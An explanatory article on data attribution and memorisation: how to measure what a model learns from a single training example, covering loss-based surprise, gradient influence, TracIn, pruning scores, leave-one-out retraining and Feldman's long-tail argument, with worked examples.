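# Measuring how much a machine learning model learns from a single training example

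## What does it mean for a model to learn from one example?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns to do a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing sentences, from data rather than from hand-written rules. A training procedure works through a large collection of examples and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit them. A training example is one item in that collection, such as a labelled image, a passage of text, or a question with its answer. Large models train on millions or billions of examples. Researchers have several ways of measuring what a single example contributed, and these methods often give different results.

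Measuring how much a model learns from one example has practical uses. Data scraped from the web contains outliers and wrong labels, and engineers would like to trace a model's faults to the examples that caused them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames this as a counterfactual question: how would a prediction change if someone altered or removed a particular example? The measure also matters for privacy, since a model that holds a lot of information about one person's email may leak it. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, also used such a measure to choose data, dropping a large share of uninformative images with little loss of accuracy. The measure is also relevant to understanding how networks learn. Harutyunyan (2023) notes in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*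 that large networks have enough capacity to memorise their training sets and still do well on new cases, and that some kinds of memorisation may even help.

### How training works

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, using a list of adjustable numbers called weights. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an amusement park charges 2 euros for entry and 0.5 euros an hour, so a model that predicts the bill from the length of the visit needs two numbers, 2 and 0.5. A neural network has many layers of arithmetic between input and output, and far more weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

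In training, the loss measures how bad a prediction was. For models that output probabilities, the usual loss is the surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Logarithms to base 2 give the surprise in bits, so the surprise is 1 bit if the correct answer had probability 1/2, 2 bits if it had 1/4, and 3 bits if it had 1/8. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, gives the example of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, for which the surprise is 0.15 bits for a head and 3.32 bits for a tail. Natural logarithms give the surprise in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the surprise for the same tail is 2.30 nats. The loss on a whole passage is the sum of the surprises at its tokens, though papers usually report the average per token.

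The gradient tells the training procedure which way to move. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If raising a weight would raise the loss, training lowers the weight, and vice versa. In the simplest rule,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that the engineer chooses. With a gradient of 4 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.04. Most large training runs use a more elaborate rule that starts from the same gradient.

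Models rarely train on examples one at a time. A training step averages the gradients over a batch of examples and then changes the weights once. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In Google's illustration, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. Language models use far more data, even small ones. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 for 9,536 steps on batches of 256 rows, each 1,024 tokens long. This was a single epoch of 2.5 billion tokens, so each row appeared once among some 2.4 million. The learning rate rose for the first 200 steps and later fell to a tenth of its peak, so how much a row could change the weights depended partly on when it appeared.

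The trained model also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the data arrives in a random order. The seed, a number that initializes the random number generator, determines both. Two runs with the same data, the same seed and fully deterministic software end with identical weights, while a different seed produces a different model from the same data.

Language models usually go through more than one stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues from those weights with a much smaller, more selective dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. A single example seems likely to have more effect among a few thousand than among billions, and in fine-tuning it also changes a model that can already do many things.

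A network may reach a low loss on its training data by storing the answers, so engineers also measure its loss on held-out data, which is not used in training. Doing well on such new data is called generalisation. Similarly, a model may learn to predict one example very well without getting better at anything else.

### Surprise is not learning

It is tempting to treat the loss on an example as the amount there was to learn from it. A coin predictor shows why this fails. Suppose the predictor gives heads the probability

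(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

Before any toss, the predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the loss on a first head is 1 bit. The probability of heads then rises to 2/3, and the loss on another head would be only 0.585 bits, a reduction of 0.415. After 98 tosses, 49 of them heads, the same predictor gives heads a probability of 50/100, so the loss on a head is again 1 bit. But that head raises the probability only to 51/101, and the loss on the next head would be 0.986 bits, a reduction of only 0.014. The two heads are equally surprising, but the first reduces the loss on the next head by about thirty times as much.

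The difference is how much evidence the predictor already had. A well-understood random process can keep producing surprises without teaching anyone anything. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each throw lands somewhere very improbable, but nobody learns from it. The paper also describes Bayesian surprise, which instead measures how far an observation shifts beliefs. For the coin, these beliefs are about its bias, and the predictor's formula follows from treating every possible bias as equally likely at the start. The first head then shifts the distribution over biases by 0.28 bits (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). The head after 98 tosses shifts it by 0.007 bits.

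Psychologists and neuroscientists face the same ambiguity. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Some measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, and others measure the resulting change in belief. For someone who wakes to snow after a forecast of sun, the first kind measures how wrong the forecast was, and the second measures how much less they now trust the forecaster.

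The gap can also run the other way, with a cheap example that teaches a lot. Imagine that only two rules are still in play for some task, and that they give opposite answers to every question. One answer costs 1 bit and settles which rule is right. Without it, a model that did no further learning would pay 1 bit on each of the next thousand questions; with it, the model pays nothing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) generalises the idea to a pretrained model with m latent hypotheses about a task: one yes-or-no label, worth 1 bit on its own, might select the right hypothesis and so supply log m bits about the task. (A learner that had weighed all m hypotheses equally would have paid the full log m bits for a label that only one of them allows, so the bargain needs a learner with cruder expectations.)

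### Four choices behind every measure

If surprise doesn't measure how much a model learns from an example, we have to measure a change in the model instead. This requires deciding what to compare the model with, what to measure, when to measure it, and whether to average over random seeds. The coin example is simple enough to show how the first three choices affect the answer.

The effect of a training example is a difference between two models, so measuring it requires choosing a model to compare against. That model might be trained without the example, trained with something else in its place, or already fully trained before the example is added. For a coin-toss predictor, seeing a head on the first toss reduces the bits needed to encode the next head by 0.415 compared with seeing no tosses, and by exactly 1 compared with seeing a tail. Both figures are correct. Other interventions are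 also possible. For example, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting a set of examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting their answers.

How much a model learns from an example also depends on whether we measure the change in its weights or in its predictions. The coin predictor has, in effect, two weights, the count of heads and the count of tosses. Every head raises both by one, so an early head and a late one change the weights equally, but their effects on predictions differ thirtyfold, as shown above. Real networks can also show this kind of gap. When Speck and Shepard replaced one row of one batch, the distance between the final weights and those of the undisturbed run was 44% of the distance produced by changing the seed, but a measure of the functional difference between the two models reached only 3% of its seed-to-seed value. Harutyunyan and colleagues likewise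 distinguish the information about an example that is in the weights from the information that the network uses in its predictions.

Changes in a model's predictions should also be measured separately for the example itself and for everything else. After the predictor sees one head, its loss on a second head is lower, but its loss on a tail is 0.585 bits higher. If the coin is fair, the average loss on a new toss rises from 1 bit to 1.085 bits. The predictor would therefore do better on a test of memory but slightly worse on a test on new cases.

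The measured effect of an example depends on when it is measured, even if the model forgets nothing. If 98 more tosses follow the first head, and half of them are heads, a predictor that counts all 99 tosses differs from one that counts only the last 98 by 0.014 bits on the next head, down from the original 0.415. The first head is still in the count, but it is now only one of 99 tosses. In a neural network, later training may also overwrite what an example did. Speck and Shepard could detect the effect of their passage on the model's prediction of that same passage fifty steps after its one appearance, but not at the end of the run.

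| Reading | First head | Head after 49 in 98 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise when the head arrives | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rise in the count of heads | 1 | 1 |
| Saving on the next head, compared with no toss | 0.415 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Saving on the next head, compared with a tail | 1.000 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Rise in average cost of a new toss, if the coin is fair | 0.085 bits | 0.00007 bits |
| Shift in belief about the coin's bias | 0.279 bits | 0.007 bits |

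The coin predictor has no seed, but a neural network does, and this is where measurement gets expensive. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a training run as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

where S is the training data, ξ the random choices of the run, F(S) the average output over all such choices, and ε the noise in this particular run. One example out of millions will usually move F very little, so the noise can easily drown it. Averaging over many seeds helps, particularly when the runs with and without the example share their starting weights and data order. In one such test, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the removal of just 50 examples over 50 seeds.

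Averaging over training runs may not always be appropriate, though. An average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and someone investigating a deployed model may care only about that model. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this distinction and observes that most existing methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. An average can also hide an effect. Suppose that without some example every run gives an answer probability 0.5, and with it half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, even though the example changed the probability in every run. For this reason, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at the whole distribution of outputs over training runs.

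Two careful measurements can rank the same examples differently and both be right, because they estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) calls this specification mismatch and separates it from approximation error, in which a method estimates a definite quantity inaccurately. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone who wants a particular conclusion about what influenced a model could try several methods and pick one that supports it. Telling mismatch from error generally requires retraining the model, which is often too expensive for large language models.

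## What does one training step on one example change?

Studying a single training step takes much less compute than retraining a model without an example, because it only requires comparing the model after the step with a copy saved just before it. If the step is small, a short formula can predict the change in loss before the step is taken. Several methods for tracing an example's effect over a whole training run build on this formula.

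### The one-step formula

Suppose a step trains on a single example z, using the simple rule from the previous section. If g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate, the step moves the weights by −η g(z). Now take another example z′. Multiplying each entry of its gradient g(z′) by the distance that the corresponding weight moved, and adding up the products, gives approximately

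change in loss on z′ ≈ −η g(z) · g(z′),

where the dot product g(z) · g(z′) is the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is positive, training on z lowers the loss on z′, and if it is negative, training on z raises it. If it is zero, the two gradients are orthogonal (at right angles) and the step leaves the loss on z′ roughly where it was.

Setting z′ = z gives the example's effect on itself, called its self-influence. The dot product of a gradient with itself is the square of its length (its norm), so the loss on z falls by about η‖g(z)‖², which is never negative. A small enough step on an example will reduce the loss on that example whether its label is right or wrong.

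Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no labels, is small enough to check by hand. With two weights, it computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the input (x₁, x₂) and gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The gradient of its loss is (p − label) times the input. In this example, both weights start at zero, and the model takes one training step on the input (1, 2) with label 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The initial probability is 0.5, so the loss is 0.693 nats and the gradient is −0.5 × (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1). The squared norm of the gradient is 1.25, so the predicted fall in loss from the formula is 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 nats.

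The step moves the weights to (0.05, 0.1). The score of the input is now 0.25, its probability of label 1 is 0.562, and the loss is 0.576, so the true fall is 0.117. The formula overshoots because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, while the formula treats it as constant along the whole step. The same step has these effects on other inputs:

| Input and label | Dot product of gradients | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
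|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), label 1 (the training example) | 1.25 | −0.125 | −0.117 |
| (2, 1), label 1 | 1.00 | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| (2, 1), label 0 | −1.00 | +0.100 | +0.105 |
| (2, −1), either label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input (2, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 2), so its score stays at exactly zero. In a neural network, a training step would usually still change the score slightly when the gradients are orthogonal, because of the terms that the formula ignores.

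### Where the approximation breaks down

Those ignored terms grow with the square of the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss in the worked example will fall by 1.25, which is more than the whole loss. It actually falls by 0.614.

Batches are less of a problem in principle, because averaging gives each example in a batch of b 1/b of its usual effect, and these contributions add up. But the total can hide individual contributions. Suppose a batch contains (1, 2) with label 1 and (2, 1) with label 0. The first example's own contribution would lower its loss by about 0.063, but the second raises that loss by 0.050. The net fall is only 0.013, which greatly understates the first example's effect.

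Momentum spreads an example's effect over many steps. In its common form, each step moves the weights along a decaying sum of past gradients. If the sum keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, an example's gradient contributes only 10% of its total push in the first step and the rest in later steps.

Adam, a widely used training rule for large models, changes the direction of the step as well. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for tracing the effects of training data, gives the resulting direction for one example. On the first step, this ratio is close to 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so each of those weights moves by about the learning rate. In the worked example, Adam would take both weights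 to 0.1. The score of (2, −1) would rise from 0 to 0.1, and with label 1 its loss would fall by 0.049, even though the two examples' gradients are orthogonal.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They reran training with one example missing from one update and recorded how the final loss on other examples changed. They compared these changes with two sets of estimates, both of which track how the effect of the example's update carries through later steps. One set assumed plain gradient descent, and the other assumed AdamW, the variant of Adam used to train the models. The table shows how well each set's ranking of the effects matched the measured ranking, as a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match.

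| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |

Using the right training rule improved the estimates in every case, but they were still poor for the image network at the highest learning rate. After correcting for the optimizer, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, which gets worse with larger steps and with more steps left to run. The one-step formula can therefore be accurate at each step and still poorly estimate what an example changed by the end of training.

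### What determines the size of the effect

The dot product gives the strength of the interaction between two examples, but not the reason for it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect into three factors. If a classifier trains on input x with label y, the change in its log-probabilities on another input x′ is approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

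G is the prediction gap, the model's probability for each possible answer minus the correct value (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others). It roughly determines how strongly the example changes the model. K measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs by multiplying the gradients of its raw output scores on x′ and on x. It roughly determines how much that change affects the prediction for x′. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities and depends only on the model's current prediction for x′.

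In the worked example, all three are single numbers. G is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. For the log-probability of label 1, A is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. K is the dot product of the two inputs, which is 5 for (1, 2) with itself, 4 for (1, 2) with (2, 1), and 0 for (1, 2) with (2, −1). The product 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 gives the predicted fall of 0.125.

The decomposition explains some mistakes that otherwise look odd. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, training on a 4 raises the probability of "4" for images of 9 that resemble it. These effects build up over many steps, and the network's predictions mix up 4 with 9 and 5 with 3 more than other pairs. The argument extends from one step to many only if K stays fairly stable during training, at least in relative terms. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption on MNIST and on language models.

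In a language model, each token of an answer is a prediction of this kind, and K depends on the answer as well as the question. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, and tracked the probabilities of other answers to 500 of those questions. The probability of the preferred answers rose throughout. Rephrased versions of them, which the models never trained on, first became slightly more probable and then less so. Training on a preferred answer initially raises the probability of similar answers too, but this effect weakens as the prediction gap shrinks, and the preferred answer's growing probability must be offset by losses among other answers. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the preferred answers, became less probable from the start.

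By contrast, when the model trained on question B and its answer, it also kept growing more likely to give that answer to question A, another training question. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this is why a fine-tuned model sometimes borrows a fact or phrase from an unrelated training answer. They also found that K doesn't track meaning very closely. Answers written by ChatGPT counted as similar even when they were about different things, perhaps because they shared a style.

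### Pushing an answer down

Some kinds of fine-tuning also train a model away from an answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, takes pairs of answers and widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to a reference model. Since probabilities sum to 1, lowering one answer's probability must raise the probability of others, but they don't all gain equally.

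A toy model's only weights are the raw scores of four answers, which have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A step that pushes one answer down raises the score of each other answer in proportion to that other answer's current probability. A learning rate of 1 gives the following results:

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
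| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the favourite, A, raises all the others. Pushing down the unlikely answer D frees only 0.008 of probability, yet A gains 0.103, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in simple models of this kind, the rejected answer always loses probability and the most probable of the remaining answers always gains. The other answers only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the rejected answer was already unlikely.

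This can make DPO lower the probability of the answers it is supposed to promote. In the experiments, nearly every tracked answer became less probable, including the preferred ones. Only the sequence of tokens that the model already gave the highest probability at each position became more probable, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. One remedy is to fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected answers first, so that DPO no longer pushes down something improbable. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the answers of models trained this way 69% of the time.

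Ren (2025) later applies the analysis to a reinforcement learning method in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same squeezing in models that take images as well as text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, but only for the first token of each answer, because whole sequences are harder to analyze.

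### Adding up the steps: TracIn

An example usually appears in several training steps, so its effects can be added up. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this TracIn. In its ideal form, the influence of a training example z on an example z′ is the total fall in the loss on z′ over all the steps that trained on z. If every step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples on z′ add up to the total fall in the loss on z′ between the start and end of training.

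Steps with one example each would be far too slow for a modern network, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, and the change in loss after a batch doesn't divide itself among the examples. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace each fall in loss with the one-step formula, giving each example its 1/b share. They also avoid replaying every step by using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The practical version is

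TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints i of ηᵢ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(z′),

where gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, a constant learning rate between checkpoints, and exactly one visit to each example between one checkpoint and the next. It also uses the gradient at the next checkpoint in place of the one at the step itself. If the worked example took a second step on the same input and saved the weights before each step, the sum would be 0.125 + 0.096 = 0.221, compared with a true total fall of 0.207.

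For single training steps of a small MNIST network, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the formula and the actual change in loss. Their low learning rates and large batches probably helped. A checkpoint from the middle of training was more informative than the last one, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened out.

TracIn does not estimate what would happen if the example were missing. Suppose the training set contains two copies of an example. Deleting one copy might change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other, but TracIn gives credit to both. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage over influence functions, which estimate the effect of deletion. I am more cautious, because the two methods measure different things and TracIn also ignores how a change in the weights alters every later step.

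The calculation now works on very large models, even though a gradient may have billions of entries. In a standard layer, the gradient for a single token is the product of two much smaller pieces, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. Longer texts require summing this over all pairs of tokens. Using methods of this kind, Liu and colleagues ran gradient-based attribution on models of up to 110 billion weights with four processors.

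### Cheap scores and data pruning

Comparing every training example with every test example is expensive, so researchers have also tried scores that need only the example itself. Three are particularly common:

- The gradient norm score (GraNd) is the length of the example's gradient at a chosen point in training, averaged over several runs.
- The error norm score (EL2N) is the length of the prediction gap, G in the decomposition above, also averaged over runs.
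- The forgetting score is the number of times during training that the model goes from classifying the example correctly to classifying it wrongly.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced the first two and justified them with a bound. Removing an example from a step can change the step's effect on any other example by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm, because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. An example with a small gradient therefore can't do much in that step. An example with a large gradient may also do little, because its gradient may be orthogonal to the ones that matter or other examples may cancel it out. The error norm approximates the gradient norm and takes less compute. In the worked example, the gradient norm is the error, 0.5, times the length of the input, 2.24. *Does 'Deep Learning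 on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) derives the same relation for a linear model with more classes.

Researchers usually test such a score by data pruning, which means dropping the lowest-scoring examples and training again. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across five seeds, the network never forgot 31% of the training images once it had learned them. Dropping the least-forgotten 30% left accuracy about the same, whereas dropping images at random quickly reduced it. Paul and colleagues found that error norms from a few epochs into training worked about as well as forgetting scores from the whole run. They could drop half of CIFAR-10, or a quarter of the harder CIFAR-100, without losing accuracy.

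The original version of the gradient norm paper reported that the score worked even before any training. Kirsch could not reproduce this and found a software bug that loaded the latest weights instead of the initial ones. With the bug fixed, choosing examples by their score at initialization was no better than choosing at random, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper. The results for the error norm computed later in training still held.

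Pruning scores have worked less well on larger datasets. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, 2022) compared ten of them on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, and most of those that had worked well elsewhere scaled poorly. In language model pretraining, *When Less is More* (2023) found that pruning by error norm did about as well as pruning at random. A simpler rule did better. It ranks the data by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) under a reference model and keeps the middle half. By 2026, the three scores were mostly used as baselines. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) compares them with newer methods that discard the hardest examples or keep those of medium difficulty.

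### Why a wrong label scores as high as a good lesson

The newer methods drop the hardest examples partly because many of them are mislabeled. If the worked example had label 0 instead of 1, its gradient would be (0.5, 1), which points the opposite way. The gradient norm, error norm and predicted effect on the example itself would stay the same, but the effect on other inputs would reverse. If the correct label of (2, 1) is 1, training on (1, 2) with the correct label lowers the loss on (2, 1) by 0.095, and training with the wrong label raises it by 0.105.

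At zero weights, the right and wrong labels are equally surprising. Later in training, the wrong label is usually more surprising, because the model has learned the right one from similar examples. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, a wrong label produces a large error. A correctly labelled photograph of something unusual can produce the same error if the model gives its true class a probability of only 0.05. We can't tell these cases apart by the error norm, although the unusual photograph may be worth learning from.

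Experiments support this. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the images forgotten most often were those with changed labels. With the original labels, removing frequently forgotten images generally hurt accuracy more than removing others, but the harm was smaller for the images forgotten most often. Paul and colleagues likewise found that the best 40% of CIFAR-10 for training excluded about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After they randomised a tenth of the labels, the best selection excluded more.

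The same property makes self-influence useful for finding labeling mistakes. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 their most plausible wrong labels, then ranked all the images by self-influence under TracIn. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images. A person still has to check the high-ranking images, since a rare but correctly labeled example may rank just as high. Deleting such an example may be a mistake if it is the only one of its kind in the training set and similar cases will come up later.

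An example that changes the model a lot in one training step does not necessarily have a lasting effect on it. Memorisation scores measure how much a model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found that these scores did not correlate with gradient norms, error norms or forgetting scores.

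## How different would the model be without the example?

The direct way to find out what an example contributed is to train the model again without it and compare the results. Statisticians did this long before neural networks became common, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* traces the idea to Cook and Weisberg's "case deletion diagnostics" of 1982. Machine learning researchers call it leave-one-out retraining. If L(z′; S) is the loss on an example z′ after training on the dataset S, then

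influence of z on z′ = L(z′; S without z) − L(z′; S).

A positive value means that training on z helped with z′. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this the conceptual gold standard, and methods that need less compute are usually meant to approximate it.

When z′ is the training example itself, the same comparison measures memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of example i for a classifier as

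mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i),

where the probabilities are over the random choices in training. "Correct" means matching the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. A typical photograph of a bee scores about 0, because the network would recognise it anyway. A photograph of a bee with the label "bobsled" scores close to 1 if the network fits its training data, since no network would guess that label from the other examples. An image that the network gets wrong even after training on it also scores 0, so a low score can mean either that the example was easy or that the network never learned it.

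The memorisation score, averaged over examples and datasets, equals the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on training data minus accuracy on new data. A network that gets 100% of its training images right but only 75% of new ones must have an average score of about 0.25. The score measures memorisation of labels only. As *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) points out, a model can memorise an example's label without memorising the example. For instance, it might store the label "bee" for an odd photograph but too little information to redraw the photograph.

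### Estimating every score from the same models

Leave-one-out retraining takes a lot of compute. Even if training involved no randomness, scoring n examples would require training n + 1 models. With random seeds, scoring each example with a standard error of σ takes roughly 1/σ² runs, so scoring 50,000 images with a standard error of 0.1 would take about five million runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found an estimator that needs much less compute. They train t models, each on a different random 70% of the data. For any example, about 70% of the models trained on it and 30% did not, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that example estimates its score. Every model contributes to every example's estimate, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset. The same models can also be used to estimate the influence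 of each training example on each test example.

Suppose there are 20 models, and that 14 of them trained on an unusual image of a bee. The counts might be as follows:

| Image to classify | Correct, trained on the bee | Correct, not trained on it | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bee itself | 12 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| A similar test image | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

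The standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the two proportions and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. Twenty models are enough to show that the network memorised the bee, but the influence on the test image could easily be noise. With 2,000 models and the same proportions, the standard errors fall to 0.018 and 0.023. Feldman and Zhang also prove a bound that holds for any true probabilities. For 2,000 models, the bound puts the typical error below 0.05.

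The estimator measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining, because it gives the average effect of adding an example to 70% of the data rather than to all of it. Larger subsets would bring it closer to the original definition but leave fewer models without each example. At the cheap extreme, *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models trained on two random halves of the data already gives an unbiased estimate for each example, though a very noisy one. (Sharing a seed between the two runs, as Speck and Shepard did, also reduces the noise.)

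### What image classifiers memorise

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing these images and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were thus somewhat more useful than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images. Feldman and Zhang suggest this is because most randomly chosen images are easy ones that the network doesn't need.

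The loss of accuracy after removing a third of the data is a poor measure of any single image's effect, so they also looked for pairs in which one training image affected one test image. They required the two images to have the same label, the training image to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the accuracy for the test image to be at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
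|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such influence | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on just one training image. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed the training images that the affected test images strongly depended on and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%, so accuracy on the other test images barely changed.

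Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which a test set shouldn't contain. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of those showed visibly similar images from different sources. The pairs were also fairly stable. About 82% reappeared when Feldman and Zhang repeated the search on CIFAR-100 with new models.

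Memorising an image often has no visible benefit. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.25, but there were only 1,015 high-influence pairs of training and test images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, also distinguishes memorised examples that help with some test case from those that don't. The number of pairs depends on the test set, however, because the benefit of memorising a rare training image can only be measured if the test set contains something like it.

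Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, and had learned to represent the unusual ones much like others in their class.

### Why accuracy on rare cases may require memorisation

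The most accurate networks memorise many outliers and wrong labels. Feldman argues that this happens because there is no way to tell in advance which rare examples will be useful.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples is drawn from a population with many distinct kinds of case, which Feldman calls subpopulations. There are 100 "atypical" kinds, each making up one case in 1,000 in the population, and 10,000 "outlier" kinds, each making up one in 100,000. On average, about 37 atypical kinds and 99 outlier kinds will appear in the dataset exactly once. If the learner can only get a kind right after memorising an example of it, then memorising the 37 atypical examples adds 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on new cases, and memorising the 99 outliers adds 0.1. But the learner has no way to distinguish the two groups, since each example is the only one of its kind in the dataset, so it has to memorise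 all 136 to gain the 3.7 points.

In general, the cost of failing to fit one of these single examples is the expected frequency of its kind, given that it appeared once among n examples:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the unknown frequency of a kind and E averages over the possible frequencies. In the example above, τ is 0.00028, or 0.28/n. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ times the expected number of single examples it fails to fit. He also works out the case of 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each unfitted single example then costs at least 0.47/n. Such examples make up about 17% of the data, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points. With ten equally common classes,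 the best achievable error is about 15%.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The frequencies must have a long tail, with enough total weight on kinds that make up around one case in n. Without that, memorising single examples gains almost nothing. The learner must not be given the frequencies beforehand, and it must be unable to infer the label of a rare kind from the other data. Learning one member of a kind must also help with the others, a property Feldman calls coupling. He shows that this holds for some linear classifiers in high dimensions, but argues only that it is likely for deep networks. The observed label must also be more likely to be right than any other. The argument does not cover a mislabelled image of a common kind, because the learner can infer the right label from similar images, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

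I think Feldman and Zhang's results support this account fairly well, especially the finding that most of the affected test images each depended on a single training image. Feldman also points to differential privacy, a training method that strictly limits the effect of any one example. In results he cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

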